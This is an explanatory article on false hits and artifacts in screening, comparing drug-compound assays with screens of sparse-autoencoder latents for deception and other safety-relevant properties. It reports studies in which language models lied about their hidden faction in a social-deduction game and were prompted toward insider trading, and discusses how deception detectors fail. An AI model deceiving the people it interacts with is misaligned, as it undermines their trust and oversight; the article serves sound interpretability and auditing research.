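# False Hits and Tool Artifacts in Large-Scale Interpretability Screening

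## How compounds and model features are screened

A screen is a large automated test that scores many candidates by one measurement to pick a few for closer study. Drug companies and university laboratories screen chemical compounds to find starting points for medicines. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, screen the internal components of language models for those connected with deception, with a model's awareness that someone is testing it, or with other properties that matter for safety. A candidate whose score passes the screen's threshold is called a hit. In both fields, many hits are false. Chemists ran into this problem decades before interpretability researchers did, and they have developed inexpensive routines for catching false hits.

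### Screening compounds

High-throughput screening developed in response to a surplus of chemical compounds. Coussens, Sittampalam and colleagues (2018) write in the *Assay Guidance Manual* that by the early 1990s chemists could produce libraries (collections of compounds) with more than 100,000 members, and that laboratories responded by using robots and microtiter plates. A plate is a plastic tray with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells. The robot puts a different compound into each well, which serves as a separate test tube.

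The assay is what happens in the well. NCGC's *Assay Guidance Manual*, an early edition of the same handbook, defines an assay by a set of reagents that produce a detectable signal. The reagents usually include the target, typically a protein involved in a disease, and something that makes the target's activity visible. The signal the machine records is called the readout, and it is usually light. Thorne, Inglese and Auld (2010) report in *Illuminating insights into firefly luciferase and other bioluminescent reporters* that 53% of the roughly 2,000 assays then in PubChem, a public database, used fluorescence and 21% used bioluminescence. A fluorescent molecule has to absorb light from a lamp before it emits its own. In bioluminescence, the light comes from a chemical reaction. Luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, combines the small molecule luciferin with oxygen and ATP, the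 cell's energy carrier, and the reaction releases a photon. Because this needs no lamp, there is little stray light, and even a faint signal stands out.

UCSF's *High-throughput Screening Steps*, the protocol of a screening centre at the University of California, San Francisco, begins with a dry run on controls alone. Positive control wells contain something known to produce the effect, and negative control wells contain nothing active. From their means μ and standard deviations σ the laboratory computes a quality score:

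Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

A Z′ score near 1 means that the two groups of wells lie far apart compared with their scatter. UCSF wants Z′ consistently above 0.5. If both groups scatter equally, their means are then more than twelve standard deviations apart. The laboratory next screens a pilot set of about 2,000 compounds, and then the full library, typically at 10 micromolar in 50 microlitres. A well counts as active if its signal lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. The laboratory retests the active compounds, usually at several doses, and later buys or makes a fresh supply of those whose activity is confirmed.

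Some screens use a biological threshold rather than a statistical one such as three standard deviations. *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* tested 25,608 compounds for the ability to stop a viral protein from attaching to a human protein that helps the virus into the cell nucleus. It counted any compound that inhibited the attachment by at least half as a hit, which gave 409 hits (1.6% of the library), and retested all of them in duplicate. A 30% threshold would have produced more hits to retest. Rockefeller University's *Preparing for High-Throughput Screening* treats the choice of threshold as practical as well as statistical, because a threshold that yields thousands of compounds is useful only to a laboratory that can follow them up, while a very strict one discards weak but real activity. It advises defining a hit and planning all the follow-up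 tests before screening begins.

This machinery measures light, which is only a proxy for whether a compound binds the target, and several steps separate the two. In a reporter gene assay, as The Scientist's *High-Throughput Screening Assays for Accelerated Drug Discovery* describes it, researchers insert the gene for luciferase downstream of a gene of interest, so that light indicates how active that gene is. Suppose the target is a protein that switches the gene on. A compound that binds and blocks the protein makes the gene less active, so the cell makes less luciferase and the well dims. But the well also dims if the compound poisons the cell or blocks luciferase without binding the target. Luciferase inhibitors can also make the signal rise. Thorne and colleagues describe some that stabilise the enzyme inside living cells, so that more of it accumulates. Researchers had previously mistaken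 such increases for activation of the gene.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, each token has an activation, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. These lists are the data that an interpretability screen analyzes.

Single neurons, the units that make up a network, are awkward to screen because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favoured superposition as the explanation, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons.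 The directions overlap, but any one token involves only a few of the properties, so the network can usually tell them apart.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. For an activation x, its encoder computes one number for each entry i of a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ:

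x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that without the second term, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating the features in it. If λ is too large, the dictionary loses information. Newer designs change the second term, for instance by allowing a fixed number of active entries per token, but they still balance accurate reconstruction against using few directions. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries for commercial models have since passed a million entries.

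To check the result, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. *SAEBench* (2025) scores this on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means the substitution hurts as much as setting the activation to zero. It concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient. The training objective includes nothing about what the directions mean or whether the model uses them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of a model's own structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity.

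A latent is one unit of the dictionary. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an activation on each input paired with a direction in the model's activation space. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture, but many papers use "feature" for both. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two latents from different dictionaries can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or activate in perfect step but have orthogonal directions.

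Some researchers prefer to work without a dictionary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the superposition explanation and attributes the jumbled neurons of early image models to ordinary faults in their architecture, most of them fixable. On this view, an SAE is a second model between the researcher and the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, select plain neurons by their automated descriptions, with no dictionary to train. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into the activation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability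 team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models and towards catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. The SAE screen is still the best documented case, and many of its problems begin when words are attached to numbers, a step the alternatives share.

### Labels and rankings

Training gives each latent an index but no description, so a person or a language model has to write a short label for it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the usual evidence for a label, which is the text on which the latent is strongly active and the output tokens that its direction makes more likely. For example, one latent in the system card's dictionary is active on boilerplate and nonsense, and it makes the token "lorem" more likely, as in the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". Staff wrote a few of the labels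 by hand, but a language model wrote most of them, since labeling a million latents by hand is hardly practical. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such label as a hypothesis about the latent that can be tested on text not used to write it.

Next comes the score. Screens for safety-relevant latents usually compare two conditions and rank the latents by how much they differ.

The two conditions may be two versions of a model. For its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran an early snapshot (a copy saved partway through training) and the final model on the same datasets. It averaged each latent's activation over tokens and listed the ten latents whose averages had risen most on each dataset. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a model before and after additional training and keeps the top 1,000 latents.

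The comparison can also be between two sets of text. In the SAE method that *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests, a separate "reader" model processes the answers of two other models. The method calculates the share of each model's answers in which each latent is active at all, picks the latents whose shares differ most, and has a language model relabel them. This favours latents that are active in many more of one model's answers, even if only weakly. Ranking by average activation can instead put a latent near the top because of a few very high values, so the two rankings can produce different hit lists from the same dictionary.

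A third design starts with a list of concepts and uses matching latents to screen transcripts. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed concepts including deception, reward hacking and distress, found latents that matched them, and flagged any training transcript on which a latent's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

In the ranking designs a person finally reads down the list and picks out the labels that sound relevant to safety.

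### Probes, interventions and circuits

Researchers often use four techniques to follow up a hit. One is the probe, a small classifier that they train on activations from labelled examples to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. A probe can show that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the model uses it.

The other three change the activations and watch the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a latent to zero. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations while the model generates text, commonly at every token. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to one prompt and "Rome" to a second. If a patch from the first run changes the second answer to "Paris", the patched location can carry the information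 that decides the answer.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. A claim about a circuit covers more than a claim about a single latent because it includes which components act on which. Automated circuit discovery is also a screen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts its feature-circuit experiments with 425,984 latents across 26 layers of a model. For each example, it compares a clean input with a corrupted one and gives each latent an attribution score, which estimates how much that latent contributes to the behaviour. Only latents whose activation differs between the two inputs can score above zero, which leaves between 10,700 and 31,100 per example. A top percentage of those becomes the circuit.

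### One latent, from activation to audit report

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the last stage of training made a model more deceptive. She has an early snapshot, the final model, 200 scenarios in which lying would be advantageous, and a dictionary of a million latents. In her report, she labels latent 731,204 "deception". The latent and its numbers are invented, but every step is ordinary practice.

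1. She runs both versions on the scenarios and records the activations at one middle layer. Another 200 scenarios would have given somewhat different averages. If one template produced all 200, quirks of the template are in the data from the start.

2. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of latents. It learned its dictionary from one snapshot and may fit the other less well, in which case a change in a latent can come from the change in fit. (Anthropic checked for this and found reconstruction error and sparsity stable across snapshots.) The direction of latent 731,204 may also be a convenience of the dictionary, with no counterpart in the model.

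3. Its average activation rises from 0.02 to 0.11, which puts it ninth in the ranking. Among a million latents some will rise by luck. Others rise because the final model writes longer or more formal answers.

4. A language model reads the twenty passages with the highest activations, finds a perjured witness, a forged painting and a card sharp, and writes "deception". Suppose that at lower activations, which nobody showed it, the latent responds to accusations of every kind, true ones included. The scenarios are full of office emails in which people accuse each other of things.

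5. The auditor goes through the top hundred labels and stops at this one. Under the label "accusations in formal writing" she would have passed over it. Reading by label favours exactly those mislabelled latents whose labels sound alarming.

6. She steers the model away from the latent's direction, and it lies less often. Perhaps a push of that size in any direction would have done the same, by making the model less coherent. She did not try one.

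7. The report states that the model's internal representation of deception grew during training. Even with a perfect label this could mislead, since a model may represent deception while it reads about a fraud or writes dialogue for a con man. Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview has a step that removes such cases.

### The two pipelines side by side

| Stage | Drug discovery | Interpretability |
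|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Library of compounds | Dictionary of latents |
| Measurement | Assay in a well | Score, such as the change in average activation |
| Stand-in for the claim | Readout: light, taken as a sign of binding | Label: a phrase, taken as a sign of what the model represents |
| Threshold | Three standard deviations, or 50% inhibition | Top ten, or top 1,000 |
| Follow-up | Retest at several doses, fresh supply | New text, ablation, steering |

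The comparison in the third row is the weakest, because a plate reader produces a number for every well before anyone interprets it, whereas a label is already an interpretation. The items in the first row also differ. A compound exists apart from the assay, so a chemist who distrusts the sample can order it from another supplier, but a latent exists only in the autoencoder that produced it.

The terms for errors carry over more easily. A false hit is a hit for which the claim the screen was meant to test is untrue, as with latent 731,204 if it tracks accusations. A chance hit is a false hit caused by random variation, and it tends to disappear when someone repeats the measurement on fresh data. An artifact is a false hit caused by the measuring tool, and it recurs whenever the same tool is used. A compound that blocks luciferase will dim the well each time the assay is repeated. Similarly,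 another run with the same autoencoder and labelling model can return latent 731,204 with the same label, so a plain retest would only make the auditor more confident in the false hit.

The checks against such errors also take their names from chemistry. A blank control runs the same pipeline on material that cannot contain what the screen is meant to find, such as a network with random weights. A positive control uses a case where that thing is known to be present. A counter-screen tests one specific rival explanation. For example, the chemist adds the compound to luciferase with no target in the well, and the auditor gives the model true accusations that involve no deceit. An orthogonal assay retests the original claim with a method that fails for different reasons, such as a binding measurement that does not use light. An interference filter is a list or rule that flags types of candidates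 known to produce false hits. Triage is the order in which a laboratory applies these tests to drop, keep or rank its hits. Its purpose is to raise the predictive value, which is the share of hits that are true.

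## Chance hits, artifacts and base rates

Whether a hit is false depends on the claim it is used to support. If latent 731,204 responds to accusations, it is a true hit for "active on accusations in formal writing" but a false hit for "represents deception", even though its score and rank are the same in both cases. Calculating a screen's predictive value therefore requires first specifying the claim its hits are meant to support.

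### Four claims about one latent

A safety report may take a latent labelled "deception" as support for any of these claims:

1. Tracking: the latent is active on text that involves deception and mostly inactive on other text.
2. Representation: the model itself distinguishes deception from other things, and the latent's direction matches that distinction.
3. Use: the model's output depends on this representation.
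4. Disposition: the model tends to deceive people in the situations the auditor cares about.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested the tracking claim for several latents of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus use a rubric to rate about 1,000 activations of each latent. The text fitted the description well where the activation was strong but less well where it was weak, so the tracking claim can hold at one activation level and fail at another. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

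A latent can also track a concept just by responding to words that often appear with it. Passages about fraud often contain words like "forged" and "alleged", and a network that passes along information about its input words will carry traces of them whether or not it has anything like a concept of deception.

A model may represent something without using it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which an activation's two entries are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that entry has no effect. They also prove, more generally, that if the activation never varies in some direction on ordinary text, no statistic computed from that text can determine the effect of pushing it in that direction.

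Showing that a latent affects a model's output also doesn't establish that the model is disposed to the resulting behaviour, because an experimenter can force a model into behaviour it would otherwise avoid. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the Anthropic paper, describes holding a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its highest observed activation. The model alternated between racist tirades and attacks on itself for writing them. The latent plainly affects the output, but according to the paper, this does not mean the model would write such things in normal operation.

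The four claims do not build on one another. A model can be disposed to deceive even if the dictionary contains no latent for deception, so failing to find one is only weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Text about lying and lying itself

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported latents for lying, power-seeking, security flaws and biological weapons, drawn from dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, since there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". The model's training data included many stories of betrayal, so something inside the model would be expected to respond to betrayal. They thought it more useful to ask when these latents become active.

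A latent can track its concept and be used by the model, yet still mislead readers about the model's disposition. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers asked the model four questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and removed every latent that was also active on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts, for entrapment, and for an artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The paper suggests that the model may draw on the last of these, a concept of harmful AI, to explain that it is trained to be harmless. On that reading, the model's disposition is the opposite of the one the latent seems to indicate.

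The reverse case is a latent that activates on stories about lying but not when the model itself misleads someone. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for this case in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden factions. Each model received an invented transcript that ended with the other players demanding to know its faction. Telling the truth would probably make the model lose. Each of the 38 models lied at least once in its 2 to 30 trials.

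The researchers then examined latents from a public dictionary for Google's Gemma models. Those with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked on at least one concrete topic.

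These results have several possible explanations. The labels may be wrong. They may be accurate for text that describes deception, while the model uses a different mechanism to lie in a game. Or the lie may depend on many latents at once, so that suppressing any one of them does not stop it. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and there are too few trials to tell which explanation is right. The results do show that a latent labeled "deception" will not necessarily detect the model's own lies.

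In their other experiment, which appeared more successful, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. They ranked latents by the difference in average activation between cases where the model traded and cases where it refused. The top labels included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". They interpret these results as patterns of ethical decision-making. A plainer reading is that some prompts resemble trading records more than others do. The latents would then reflect a real difference between the two groups of text, but would be false hits for anything about ethics.

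### A million latents, twenty of them relevant

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000,000 latents, of which 20 are relevant to the claim the auditor has chosen. Her screen flags 90% of the relevant latents (its sensitivity) and 1% of the irrelevant ones (its false-positive rate). These would be respectable figures for a medical test, but here the screen returns 18 true hits and about 10,000 false ones, so its predictive value is 18 / 10,018, or about 0.18%.

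In general, if a share π of the candidates is relevant, s is the sensitivity and α the false-positive rate,

predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)α)

The share π is called the base rate, and its small size is the main reason the screen's predictive value is low here. With 2,000 relevant latents instead of 20, the same screen would have a predictive value of 15%.

Odds make it easier to see what further tests contribute. Before the screen, the odds that a given latent is relevant are about 1 to 50,000. A relevant latent is 90 times as likely to pass as an irrelevant one, so each pass multiplies the odds by 90. One pass raises them to 1 to 556. Passing two more independent tests of the same quality raises them to almost 15 to 1, a predictive value of about 94%. However, on average only 14.6 of the 20 relevant latents pass all three tests.

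That calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent, meaning that an irrelevant latent that has passed one test is no more likely than any other irrelevant latent to pass the next. Fresh prompts make the tests independent in this sense for chance hits, but not for artifacts.

Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 false hits are artifacts and pass every retest. The table follows both versions through four tests.

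| Tests passed | True hits left | False hits, all by chance | Predictive value | False hits, 500 of them artifacts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 100 | 14% | 595 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 1 | 94% | 501 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 13.1 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 500 | 2.6% |

When artifacts are included, the predictive value never reaches 3%. It falls after the third test because each further test still discards a tenth of the true hits, and almost no chance hits are left to remove. If the fourth test instead uses a different tool that has the same 90% sensitivity and lets through only 1% of the artifacts, about 13 true hits and 5 false ones remain, and the predictive value rises to 72%.

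The figures are invented, and nobody knows how many of a model's latents bear on deception. Chemists, by contrast, can measure a screen's predictive value by making the compounds and testing them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* discusses one screen that led to tests of 1,293 high-ranking molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. Of these, 247 (19%) were true inhibitors. Artifacts in chemistry also recur much as the table assumes. *Identification of Compounds That Interfere with High‐Throughput Screening Assay Technologies* (David, Walsh and colleagues, 2019) describes compounds that disturb the measuring technology and so give false readouts in many assays, whatever the target.

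### Correcting for the number of tests

Statistics has well-developed methods for dealing with chance hits, starting with the p-value, which is the probability that a latent with no real difference between the two conditions would score at least as high as the observed score. A threshold of three standard deviations, used in many chemical screens, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00135 if the noise follows a bell curve. At that threshold, about three inactive compounds would pass in a pilot set of 2,000, but about 1,350 irrelevant latents would pass in a dictionary of a million. Brain-imaging researchers demonstrated this problem by finding apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

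Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the most common correction in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, the share of false hits on the list averaged over imagined repetitions of the whole study. The researcher chooses a tolerable rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) q

She then keeps the first k candidates. For example, if ten latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.044, 0.048, 0.21, 0.35, 0.52, 0.74 and 0.90, and q is 10%, the limits are 0.01 for rank 1, 0.02 for rank 2, and so on. The fourth p-value is above its limit of 0.04, but the fifth is below its limit of 0.05, so she keeps the first five latents.

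If most of the m candidates are irrelevant, a cutoff at p lets through about m × p false hits. When k candidates pass, the estimated false share is m × p / k, and the rule picks the longest list for which this share is at most q. For a million latents and a list of 20, the cutoff has to be two in a million, or about 4.6 standard deviations. The original proof assumes independent tests. Later work extended it to some kinds of positive correlation, but latents that partly duplicate each other may not fit either case.

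The correction has no effect on artifacts. If latent 731,204 rose because the final model writes more formally, its averages really differ between the two versions, and more data will only make the p-value smaller.

Group differences in the data can have the same effect. When Guo and colleagues pooled prompts with different answers and lengths, contrasts between those groups made up most of a typical probe's coefficient, so they analysed each group separately. Treating every token from one template as an independent observation is a related mistake, and it makes p-values far too small.

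Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. A measured difference is the true difference plus an error, and the latents at the top of a ranking are disproportionately those whose errors happened to point upward. Among a million latents with no true difference, the highest score will typically lie almost five standard deviations above zero. If true differences and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances τ² and σ², then

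expected true difference = measured difference × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true differences and the measurement noise have equal variances, the true difference is on average half the measured one. The activation of latent 731,204 rose by 0.09 in the audit, so the best guess for its true rise would be 0.045.

The usual way to guard against chance hits is to select latents on one part of the data and measure them on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on a development set and re-evaluates them on a test set. It calls a latent a "candidate" until the latent passes both the re-evaluation and a comparison with matched controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the autoencoder, 20% to score the latents and 20% for a final test of what the selected latents do.

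### Knockoffs

Latents overlap, so it is hard to tell which of several correlated ones accounts for an outcome. The knockoff method compares each latent Xⱼ with a knockoff X̃ⱼ, an artificial column of numbers that the researcher generates to meet two conditions. First, swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so each knockoff is as correlated with the other latents as the original is. Second, the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real latents contain. The researcher ensures this by generating them without looking at the outcome.

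The researcher then fits one model to the real and artificial columns together and computes, from the fitted coefficients β,

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent contributes nothing, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The negative scores therefore serve as a gauge of chance: the number of latents at or below −t estimates how many irrelevant ones lie at or above t. The method uses the smallest threshold t for which

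(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Of the 32,768 latents at one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more observations than columns. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

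This is a reasonable way to draw up a list, but the experiment does not support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents "represent noise or spurious correlations".

A latent can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or the sample is small. It can also miss because the method tests whether a latent adds information once all the other latents are known. If two latents respond to the same angry adjectives, each is largely redundant given the other, and the fitted model may rely on only one of them, even though both are associated with sentiment. In the recipe Enkhbayar used, near-duplicate latents also make the knockoffs more like the originals, so a latent with a true association is harder to distinguish from its own knockoff.

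The rejected scores are close to evenly split by sign, with 203 positive and at most 180 negative. Many of the rejected latents may well be irrelevant to sentiment, but a latent can be irrelevant to sentiment without being noise, for example if it responds to dates or French place names.

Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the five most negative scores, from −0.445 to −0.297, as "actively misleading" for the task. But negative scores are expected from irrelevant latents, and the method uses them to set the threshold. Interpreting the lowest five as meaningful repeats the error the procedure is meant to prevent, which is mistaking chance results for real effects.

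The guarantee depends on making the knockoffs correctly. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same averages and correlations as the latents, but sparse latents are not distributed that way. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on 5.2% of the inputs, so its column is almost all zeros with an occasional positive value, whereas a Gaussian column has hardly any exact zeros and many negative values. The two are easy to tell apart, which breaks the swapping condition. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation, and the 10% is best read as a target rather than a guarantee.

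The reported separation between the selected and rejected latents is also weak support. Selected scores averaged 5.4 times the average size of rejected ones, but dividing any list at a threshold produces some separation. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same sentences used to fit it. The paper notes that association with an outcome does not imply causal importance, so the model may never use a given latent on the list of 129 for sentiment.

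### Rare artifacts at the top of the list

Docking, a computational form of drug screening, is closer to an SAE screen than laboratory screening with robots and plates is. A program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein, tries a virtual molecule in its binding pocket in many positions, and estimates how tightly the molecule would bind. Nobody has to make the molecules first, so the libraries can be enormous. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the catalogue of purchasable molecules at close to 100 billion and reports that researchers typically look only at the top 0.01% or 0.001% of the ranking, or even less.

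Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that as the library grew, the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily, but the single best score moved further ahead of the rest. The molecules responsible scored well because of gaps in the scoring formula, not because they fit the protein unusually well. Some were bent into strained shapes, and for others the program underestimated the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Below rank 100,000, these artifacts almost disappeared.

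Lyu and colleagues explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that scores above everything else, and the laboratory can afford to make 100 molecules, however large the library is. A library of a million contains 10 artifacts, which take up 10 of the 100 places. A library of a billion contains 10,000 artifacts, enough to fill all 100.

This can happen even if only some artifacts score at the top, as long as artifact scores spread more widely than ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary candidates' scores follow a bell curve, and one candidate in 100,000 is an artifact, with the same average score but three times the spread. About 1 of the top 100 will be an artifact in a library of a million, 8 in a library of ten million, 51 in a hundred million, and nearly all 100 in a billion. A larger library pushes the cutoff further into the tail, where ordinary candidates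 become rare faster than artifacts do. Chemists who first check their scoring formula on a few thousand known molecules will probably never see the problem, because artifacts are too rare to appear in the check.

As one remedy, Lyu and colleagues propose picking molecules from lower in the ranking as well as from the very top. In their simulation, they took 20 molecules from each of five bands of the ranking, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the larger libraries, this cut the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It works because a large library has many molecules with good scores, and those ranked slightly lower may be about as likely to bind.

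The other remedy is to rescore the top molecules with a method that has different weaknesses. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on the enzyme AmpC with 128 high-ranking, previously untested molecules. The second method flagged 39 as likely artifacts, and none of them detectably inhibited the enzyme. Of the other 89, 57% did, compared with 40% of all 128.

Some rescoring methods work better than others. One alternative formula caught at most 24 of the 39 and wrongly flagged 9 true inhibitors, according to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a Practical Fragments blog post about the study. In older data on nine other targets, the method that had worked on AmpC flagged one potent binder for each of three targets. *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (2025) tested rescoring methods ranging from simple formulas to quantum mechanics,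 and none reliably separated known binders from inactive compounds across all its assays. Rescoring seems better at catching molecules that score well because of a specific gap in the original scoring than at ranking the rest.

Large libraries can still be worth screening despite these problems. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a library of 2.6 billion molecules gave more potent compounds than one of 7 million, and a higher hit rate among the top-scoring molecules, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. The strongest true binders are rare, so a larger library is more likely to include them as well as high-scoring false hits.

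Lyu and colleagues expect rare artifacts in most kinds of library screen, including ordinary high-throughput screening and genetic screens. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who reads the top ten labels, whether the dictionary has one million entries or 34 million. The comparison is looser for true hits. A larger chemical library keeps the old molecules and adds new ones, whereas a larger dictionary is a new set of latents. Anthropic's dictionary of one million had one latent for San Francisco, and its dictionary of 34 million had eleven. One true finding can therefore produce many true hits, so the number of hits no longer measures the number of discoveries.

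*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a gap like the one in docking, in a score for latents. The score divides how often a token appears when the latent is active by how often it appears overall, so a high value should mean that the latent is specific to that token. Suppose the text has N tokens and the latent is active f times, including on all c occurrences of a rare token. The score is then (c / f) / (c / N) = N / f, which doesn't depend on c. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a latent that is active once, on a word that occurs once, scores 100,000. A latent that is active 50 times, on all 50 occurrences of its word, scores only 2,000 despite having far more evidence behind it. Ranking latents by how often they are active has the opposite problem, and every latent it selected as most interpretable had "the" as its top token.

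## Artifacts of the feature dictionary

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to follow the photographs. Because the fish was dead, these findings had to be artifacts of the analysis. Interpretability researchers can make a similar control from any model by replacing its weights with random numbers.

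### A random network that predicts sentiment

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, then split the averages into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

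The correlations are chance hits. At a 5% threshold, about one useless component in twenty will pass, and Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. They call this the easy case. The probe's result is harder to dismiss. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a sentence with "awful" in it produces different activations from one with "superb", and a probe can learn the difference from labelled examples, using information that was already in the text.

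Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a result with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher computes some score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and runs the same pipeline on B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

The first experiment compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 random copies of it, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a second experiment, on parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), only the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places. Its random control kept the trained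 embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

Comparing latents against randomized copies of the network does not scale easily to a million latents. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, but a list of 20 hits from a million candidates can require p-values near two in a million. That would take half a million random networks, each with its own dictionary. Running the whole screen on one or two random copies and counting the hits takes less compute. If the trained model yields 40 latents with labels about deception and a random copy yields 30, the auditor knows that most of her list could have come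 from a network that had learned nothing, but she can't tell which entries.

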